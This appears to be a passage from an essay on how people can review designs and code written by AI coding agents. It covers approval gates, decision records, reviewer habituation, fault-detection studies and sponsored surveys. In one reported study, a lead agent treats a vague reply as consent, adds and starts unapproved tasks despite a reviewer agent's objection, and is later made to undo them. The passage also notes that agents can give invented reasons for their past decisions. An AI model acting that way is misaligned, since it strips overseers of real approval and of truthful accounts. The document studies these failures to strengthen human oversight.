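The user still gets a prompt when a teammate needs permission to edit a file or run a command. Anthropic calls plan approval "the designed exception" to this. If the user has switched off permission prompts for the lead, the teammates also run without them. Even with prompts on, a prompt about one file doesn't show enough to judge a design. If the engineer asks to create the file for the nightly job, the user can read every line without learning why the job runs every night. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, recommends treating code review and the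 approval of actions as separate checks, and a design needs its own check as well.

The simplest way around this is to ask the team for only a design document, read it, and then start the build in a new session. Some tools work this way by default. Osmani notes that Google's coding agent Jules shows its plan to the user and waits for approval before writing any code. The user can still approve the plan without reading it.

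Agents can also treat a person's answer as approval that the person never gave. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied their own use of Claude Code under rules that required their approval at every stage. In one project, the lead agent asked whether to keep a book chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to a list they had already approved.

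A reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The lead agent edited and started them within two minutes without asking, and the researchers later ordered it to undo the replacement. Approval is safer if the person giving it specifies what it covers, for example "I approve weekly trading and the definition of 'date', but not the choice of data supplier."

### What only a person can settle

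The request to rank 500 shares and propose trades doesn't specify the goal. The firm might want the highest possible return, or it might accept a lower return to have fewer bad months. It must also set limits, such as the largest loss it could survive.

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the late 1990s, starts with these questions. In *ATAM*, Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) set out nine steps for a group of people to evaluate a software design. After an introduction, the project manager presents the business goals and constraints before the architect presents the design. The group must also state goals that an observation could show the design has failed to meet, so Kazman and colleagues reject "The architecture shall be modifiable and robust." They use scenarios instead, which pair an event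 with the response the system should give. For the share-ranking service, one might be "If the supplier's prices arrive an hour late, the trade proposals are still ready before the market opens."

Someone also has to decide who bears the risk. Partners who invest their own money can choose to risk a fifth of it. If the money belongs to clients, the firm needs to know what losses those clients have agreed to. An agent loses nothing in either case, so whoever will answer for a loss should take part in the review.

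The agents also lack some facts because nobody has written them down. The firm may plan to change brokers in the spring, or it may forbid trading in companies it advises. The architects who judged the MAAD panel's designs made a similar point about their own unwritten knowledge. The agents can't look up a rule they have no reason to think exists, but the user can ask colleagues what would make the service unusable for them.

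Finally, a person should decide which goal takes priority when two conflict. In the sepsis experiment, the agents made this decision. Kazman and colleagues call a property of a design a tradeoff point if it strongly affects two or more goals, and they regard these as the most critical decisions in a design. The update schedule is a tradeoff point, and agents can calculate what each schedule costs, but they can't know how much the firm would pay for fresher prices.

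### Ranking the remaining choices

A design may contain a hundred choices, and nobody can study them all equally closely. Kazman and colleagues focus on the decisions with the most far-reaching consequences, which are also the hardest to change once the system is built. This suggests ranking choices by how hard they would be to reverse after launch and, when two are similarly hard to reverse, by how many parts of the system depend on each.

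The table applies this to six choices in the share-ranking service, starting with the hardest to reverse. It includes trading frequency because the agents can use calculations to narrow that choice once the firm has said how much risk it accepts.

| Choice | What reversing it would take | Parts that depend on it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep each day's data exactly as the supplier sent them | Impossible for past days, unless the supplier kept a copy | Simulation, record of why the service proposed each trade | A person |
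| How often to trade | New features, a new nightly job and perhaps a new data contract | Features, nightly job, simulation, trade proposals | A person, using the agents' calculations |
| What "date" means in the ranking table | Correcting every part that reads the column and recalculating stored results | Storage, simulation, trade proposals, daily report | The agents, with a person checking a sample row |
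| The ranking formula | Replacing one part and rerunning the simulation | None, if the ranking table keeps the same form | The agents, subject to tests |
| The most the service may trade in a day | Changing one number | Trade proposals | A person |
| The layout of the daily report | Changing one file | None | The agents |

Before building starts, a person should check whether the service will keep the original figures when data suppliers correct old prices and company accounts. If it keeps only the corrected version, later simulations will use figures that nobody had on the dates being simulated, and the firm can't go back and save the originals.

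The ranking falls short for the daily trading limit. The limit takes a minute to change, but the firm can't undo trades that a wrong limit allowed. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) calls the damage a fault could do its "blast radius", and weighs it alongside how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A person should therefore check any choice that could lose a lot of money quickly, even if it is easy to change.

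A reviewer can also make a choice easier to reverse instead of trying to get it right the first time. For example, the firm could buy data by the month instead of signing a three-year contract, and start saving the supplier's original files on the first day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly suggests providing checkpoints for agents' actions, so that developers can undo mistakes instead of having to catch every one in advance.

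### What to demand from the agents

A user who asks only for "a plan" will probably not get the information needed to judge it. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) examined 85 plan files that developers had saved alongside their code. Of these, 54 had a section on the steps to carry out, 46 on the files involved and 40 on testing, but only 21 had one on design constraints and decisions. No plan was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring possible designs. Because 66 of the files came from a single project, the proportions may not be typical.

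Abubakar and colleagues suggest steps, files and tests as the minimum contents of a plan. That may be enough for an agent that is carrying out a decision. A person who is judging the decision should also ask the agents for:

- every assumption, with its source, which can be the user, a file, a calculation or a guess
- the options they rejected, with the reasons
- the objections they dropped, and what evidence or argument answered each one
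- every interface, with one row of real data filled in
- tests that would show the design to be wrong, with the result that would count as failure

The list of assumptions should include those behind decisions that everyone likes. Kazman and colleagues use the term "non-risk" for a good decision that rests on assumptions, which are often unstated. They record non-risks too, because a non-risk can become a risk when an assumption changes. For example, updating company accounts weekly is a non-risk as long as the accounts change only a few times a year.

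Agents may leave out things that their instructions require. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, a reviewer agent compared each document with a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found that 15 of 20 documents had at least one defect serious enough to block the work. The most common was a technical claim in a specification with no proof, although the rules required the agent to confirm every such claim in a source it had opened. The next most common were acceptance criteria that depended on opinion and checks that nobody could run as written. No person verified the findings independently, so some may have been false alarms.

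Even a complete list of rejected options can be wrong about why they were rejected. An agent asked afterwards why the panel rejected weekly trading, for example, can give a convincing reason that played no part in the debate. The user should save the agents' first proposals and messages and check a few of the list's entries against them.

Someone also has to read the lists. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, an agent noted in four separate tasks that a chapter's text never mentioned two of its figures. The lead agent copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the researchers read the chapter themselves.

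### Recording each decision

Software teams already have a format for much of this, the architecture decision record. *Architecture Decision Record* (Fowler, 2026) describes it as a short document, typically one page, that explains a single decision. The programmer Michael Nygard proposed the format in 2011. arc42, which publishes guidance on documenting software designs, lists his five fields as title, context, decision, status and consequences (including bad ones). Fowler also recommends recording the serious alternatives, the team's confidence in the decision, and any change that should make the team reconsider it.

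A record for the trading frequency might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | How often the service trades |
| Status | Proposed |
| Context | The user asked for a daily ranking but didn't specify how often to trade |
| Decision | Trade once a week |
| Alternatives | Daily trading uses fresher rankings but costs more; monthly trading costs less but uses older ones |
| Consequences | Lower trading costs, but some trades will rely on a ranking that is up to a week old |
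| Confidence | Low, because nobody has simulated weekly trading |
| Reconsider if | The broker changes its charges |

The context line shows that an agent filled a gap, which a reader couldn't tell from the sentence "The service rebalances daily" alone. The status should change to "accepted" only when a person accepts the decision. After that, nobody edits the record. If the firm later switches to monthly trading, a new record replaces this one, which stays on file marked "superseded". Anyone investigating an old loss can then see which rule applied at the time.

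The "reconsider if" line also keeps a review from making a choice too hard to change. Mieczkowski and colleagues' debugging teams did much better when they could revise the division of work as they learned more, and designs may also turn out better when they can be revised this way.

Fowler thinks that writing a record may be even more valuable than having it, because writing brings out disagreements that people then have to discuss. A user who lets agents write every record loses some of that benefit. For the top-ranked choices, it is worth writing the decision and the reasons personally, then asking the agents to find problems with both.

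### The review, step by step

Bass, Clements and Kazman, in slides for their textbook, suggest involving 12 to 15 stakeholders when ATAM is used on a large, business-critical system. The share-ranking service might need only the user, a trader, and whoever will have to repair it when it fails before the market opens. At least one reviewer should have had no part in the project, in line with the advice in *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation* (Abowd, Bass and colleagues, 1997). The user who wrote the prompt may overlook in the design whatever they forgot to put in the prompt.

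The review could then go as follows:

1. Before opening the design, write a page with the goal, its limits, who bears the losses, and which goal gives way if two conflict.
2. Read the assumptions. Correct any that misstate what the user wanted, open the files behind a few others, and mark every guess.
3. Rank the choices, add any that could lose a lot of money quickly, and read the decision records for those at the top.
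4. Read the dropped objections, and reopen any that the agents outvoted or watered down without evidence.
5. Follow one share through the design on an ordinary day, and again on a day when the supplier's data arrive late.
6. Have an agent build a small, crude version of the whole service and run it on real data.
7. Approve the design, return it or stop it, in writing, and name what the decision covers.

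Writing the goal first matters because a reader can easily adopt the goals of a polished design. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns against approving a plan because it is long or confident. It recommends commenting on specific weaknesses, defining what "complete" means, and continuing until the most consequential uncertainties are gone. It also notes that approving a plan in Claude Code changes how freely the agent may act afterwards. One option requires the user to approve each edit, while others let the agent continue with much less supervision, so the user should choose the level of supervision separately from judging the design.

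For the trial in step 6, the agent might use ten shares and three months of past prices. It would build a rough version of every part, from importing the data to writing the daily report, and take the trading costs from the broker's bills. The user should pick some shares that are hard to handle, which could include a company that went bankrupt during those months and one that split its shares, replacing each with several cheaper ones. A split makes the price drop overnight although nobody has lost money, and a program that doesn't account for splits will treat the drop as a crash.

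A person then takes one proposed trade and works out by hand which prices it was based on, when those prices became known, and what the trade would have cost. Within an hour, this check could expose the "date" mistake or a missing trading cost. The agent should also time one nightly update on all 500 shares. Ten shares over three months are far too few to show whether the ranking would make money, so nobody should treat a profit in the trial as a reason to build.

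Abowd and colleagues recommend reviewing a design early enough to reverse decisions cheaply but late enough to analyse its performance. The trial also helps with this, because a crude working version provides performance figures at that stage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing teams of agents in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. After the full build, the firm could test the service this way, first on live prices without placing orders and then with a small amount of money.

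### Whether early review saves work

The best figures on design review are about 30 years old and come from the telephone company AT&T. Abowd and colleagues report that AT&T had carried out about 300 full reviews on projects of at least 700 staff days. A review took 70 staff days on average, and project managers estimated that it cut a project's costs by 10%. At that rate, the saving would just cover the review on a project of 700 staff days and exceed its cost on a larger one.

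This evidence is weak because the savings are the managers' own estimates, with no comparison between similar projects with and without a review. The figures also come from workshops whose organisers invited people who had experience with design reviews or were committed to them.

The rest of the workshops' evidence on savings is mostly anecdotal. An early analysis of a system for transferring money between banks found that it could handle only half the required amount. Another company spent $20 million on a database project without a review, then cancelled it largely because the design caused performance problems. These stories show that a review can prevent a disaster, but people rarely report reviews that found nothing.

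The evidence is even weaker for designs that agents build. Osmani writes that fixing a bad plan takes far less work than fixing bad code, but gives no measurements. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes developers who review a plan before the agent does a lot of work, and one who finds it less tiring to review code after telling the agent exactly how to build it. Abdo and Brom did not run a comparison without their approval gates, and Abubakar and colleagues say it is still unclear how plan files affect results. Early review probably saves work on large designs, but nobody has measured how much it saves when agents write the code.

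### Why not just rebuild?

AT&T's figures come from a time when people wrote all the code. If agents can build the share-ranking service in an afternoon for $50, the user could sensibly skip reviewing the ranking formula and the report layout, see what goes wrong and have the agents build it again. Step 6 of the review also relies on code being this cheap to produce.

Rebuilding the software can fix a fault only if someone notices it. The "date" mistake makes the simulated profits look better, so the user would have no reason to rebuild. Agents that start from the same incomplete request may also fill the gap with the same guess. Rebuilding replaces only the code, so it can't recover data that the firm never saved, cancel a contract or undo a trade. Osmani argues that agents have made code quick to write but haven't helped people become confident in it any faster. A person would have to regain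 that confidence for each rebuilt version.

A rough calculation can help the user decide. If *p* is the chance that the design has a serious fault, *c* the chance that a review would catch it, *L* the loss if nobody catches it before the build, and *R* the cost of the review, then the review is worth doing when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious fault, and a review would catch half of such faults and cost $400 in people's time. The review then pays for itself if an undetected fault would cost more than about $2,700. If the only loss is a $50 rebuild, the review isn't worth doing. If the firm puts $10 million into a service that loses 2.6% a year to trading costs, it will lose about $5,000 in the first week, which is already more than $2,700.

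## Whether human reviewers can keep up

Whether that review is worth $400 depends on *c*, the chance that it catches a serious fault. The example assumed that *c* was one half. If the reviewer approves the design without examining it, *c* is close to zero, but the written approval looks the same as one given after a careful review.

### How an approval becomes empty

Reviewers struggle to keep up partly because they have more code changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes, ending in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number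 of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before.

People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later reversed also didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how hard the code is to maintain. It would also miss the "date" mistake in the share-ranking service, because developers wouldn't reverse a change that makes profits look better.

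Reviewers may also grow used to approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. The study suggests that reviewers had begun approving by reflex as their workload grew, though approval rates alone can't rule out that they had learned which work to trust.

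Other data suggest that people have become more careful. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Among agent-written changes that developers accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones.

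Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 articles and forum threads to work out why AI-written code is difficult to review. Many programmers say that clean, professional-looking code makes them less careful, and that code is hard to judge when no person decided what it was meant to do. These are opinions, and AI may have written some of the texts, but both complaints could apply equally to a design document. A line such as "The service rebalances daily" reads well, but the reason for it may be in messages between agents that the user never opened.

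Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, makes both problems worse. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which several agents prepare a small change to a program's appearance for review. One links the change to an unrelated problem report, and the developer approves the link because it looks authoritative. Another then summarises the change using the wrong report, and a third picks reviewers with the wrong expertise. A careless approval of "daily" could mislead the share-ranking agents in the same way.

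### How well people find faults

Even people who do check often miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests didn't catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

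They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome. The table shows where the main way of reaching a fix failed.

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from a general check and from reading the code. So in most of the failures, people did something that looked like reviewing. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not have exposed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

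Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of the difference may be time spent on the repair. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, but both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

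Participants seemed more alert after an obvious failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came straight after one where the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that a single success restores trust, though the evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people.

The overall rate of 39% depends on the faults the researchers chose, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Some participants also said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. If a design review did no better than 39%, an undetected fault in the share-ranking service would have to cost more than about $3,400, instead of $2,700, for the $400 review to pay for itself.

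*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a design review, because participants judged statements of what a program should do. The 86 programmers each saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the result must meet. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct, assuming that the function was. They correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

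One function listed the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion about it looked reasonable but rejected the right answer if an item appeared twice in the first list. Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, yet made people more confident than no explanation did.

If a design document contained 20 statements of this kind, four of them wrong, a reviewer working at these rates would accept about 12 of the 16 correct statements and two of the four wrong ones. About 14% of the accepted statements would be wrong, compared with 20% before the review. The reviewer would also send back about four correct statements. Neither experiment used a design document, so the real figures could be better or worse.

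Labelling a document as AI-written probably wouldn't make reviewers catch more problems. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reviewers gave code the same scrutiny whether or not it was labelled as AI-written, though the label made them take longer. All the code was human-written. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) varied two labels on code samples, the author's job title and whether the author had used AI. Only the job title biased reviewers' ratings. A section signed by a "principal engineer" agent might sway readers in the same way, although the job titles in the study belonged to supposed human authors.

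Asking an agent to explain the work doesn't necessarily reduce the reviewer's workload. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code raised people's workload at every level of experience. They still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding.

A firm can measure its own reviewers the way these researchers did, by planting known faults. For example, a colleague could add five errors to a copy of the share-ranking design, and the reviewer would look for faults without knowing where the errors are. If the reviewer finds only two of the five, the review probably missed real faults too. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though these researchers didn't test that.

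### What a sponsored survey can show

A survey published in November 2026 suggests that many software teams recognise these problems. LeadDev, which publishes and runs events for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. Kerner (2026) reports the results in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*.

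| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before accepting it | 82% |
| They understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail | 58% |
| Their organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| They are very confident they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
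| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider design | 18% |
| Their organisation has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code | 14% |

The first and third rows overlap, so at least some organisations use both people and agents. These rows and the low figures for confidence and context suggest that human review is still common but often incomplete.

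CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe they lack reviewers. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that a survey for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, found the main bottleneck in debugging, understanding code and maintenance. The *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* from Sonar, which sells verification tools, reports that 76% of developers can't verify AI-written code fast enough. All three surveys may describe real difficulties, but each highlights the one its sponsor offers to solve.

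Some support comes from a source that doesn't sell review tools. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that in January engineering directors began to describe the bottleneck as moving from coding to review.

If LeadDev's respondents were a random sample, the 45% figure would have a margin of error of about five points. That margin doesn't cover bias in who answered or how LeadDev worded the questions. The survey is most useful for what respondents can observe directly, such as whether their organisation has review standards. It can't show how many faults reviewers miss, and the low confidence figure is hard to interpret because confidence was a poor guide in the experiments. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users, so most of the organisations probably can't tell whether their reviews work.

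### Have unreviewed agents caused damage?

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, cites a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-written code. A precise account from an affected organisation would be better evidence, because it could show what went wrong and whether a reviewer could have seen it.

Nobody has linked either of the two most prominent recent outages to AI, as Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work*. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide for about a day. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped every departing flight in the country for more than four hours.

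Microsoft said that AI agents played no part in the failure, according to Woodruff (2026) in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. The company's initial report, as Woodruff summarises it, traced the failure to a fix it had installed in July on the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug, unnoticed for more than three months, that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. Woodruff argues that this software had been through the usual human design, review and testing. Another reviewer might also have missed the bug, since it appeared only under that load, but a test that reproduced the load would have had a better chance of catching it.

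AI contributed indirectly to some other outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that AI is uncovering security flaws that companies then hurry to fix. Some of these fixes have caused system failures, according to the article. AI can therefore overload the people who check software even when it doesn't write the code.

None of these outages is a documented case of damage from one agent's unreviewed work, let alone a team's. Roda does say incidents over the past year have shown AI tools making changes faster than people can check them. But the case for human review of a panel's design rests mainly on the experiments and the harm a mistake could do, rather than on a known disaster.

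### Should people stop reading code?

Some programmers have responded to the volume of code by no longer reading it. Bronsdon (2026) writes in *My Robot Army*, "I don't read code anymore," and argues that a person who reads every change slows the agents down. Bronsdon defines the task and its limits. One agent writes the code and runs automatic checks, and agents from other model families review it. A lead agent then verifies their findings and repeats the checks on the final version. Bronsdon questions the lead agent about the evidence and decides anything that needs human judgment.

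Osmani argues that review has become the most valuable skill in software because the hard part is now deciding whether to trust the code. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. As teams used more AI, incidents per change rose by 242.7%, and changes accepted without any review rose by 31.3%. These figures look much worse than those from the company that He and colleagues studied, but incidents and reversed changes are different measures. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market.

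The two positions rest on different assumptions.

| Question | Bronsdon | Osmani |
|---|---|---|
| How high are the stakes? | Low enough for most code, but not for critical infrastructure or code that could endanger lives | They vary from project to project, mainly with the harm a fault could do |
| Can tests replace reading? | Usually, if other model families also review the code | Largely, for one person's new project with no users |
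| What should the person do? | Set the task, question the evidence and make the judgment calls | Decide whether the change is right, using agents to sort the queue |

Bronsdon's position has become stronger as AI reviewers have improved. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Counting only its five most serious comments, the best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that the original review had missed and people had discovered only after accepting the change.

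Detection fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. All the test cases came from bugs that somebody eventually found, so the study can't show how many faults both people and AI miss. Yang and colleagues conclude that projects still need people in the process. They also found that using several review agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while a single agent prompted to explore further improved it by 5.8% at only 10% more cost.

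Tests have a similar weakness, because they check only what somebody thought to specify. In a very small experiment, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a handful of functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were in order, but missed the wrong method and declared the code correct. Reviewers from three model families showed the same range of results, so adding a reviewer from a second family doesn't reliably supply the missing knowledge.

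Both programmers would let agents do much of the checking but would demand more care when a fault could do serious harm. The chief executive of CodeRabbit, which sells reviews, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without a human review, but that changes to payments, access rights or database structure should go to an engineer responsible for that area. The programmers' writings that Agarwal and colleagues analysed make the same distinction. Requiring a person to approve every change causes delays, and limiting that rule to important changes can speed up the rest.

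A person who stops reading code may gradually lose the ability to judge the agents' evidence. Agarwal and colleagues propose, as a theory to test, that shallow reviews can leave people with less understanding and skill, which makes their next reviews even shallower. Advanced programmers did better in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which is consistent with this theory, but the experiment didn't follow anyone's skills over time.

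For the share-ranking service, the user could leave the daily report's layout to the agents and their tests, but have a programmer read the code that sizes and proposes trades. Whether or not people need to review code, someone needs to read the design document closely, because it determines what the tests should check. If nobody has specified that a morning trade can't use that evening's prices, the agents can write hundreds of tests that all pass without catching that error. The design document is also easier to keep up with, since it is a single document rather than a constant stream of code changes.
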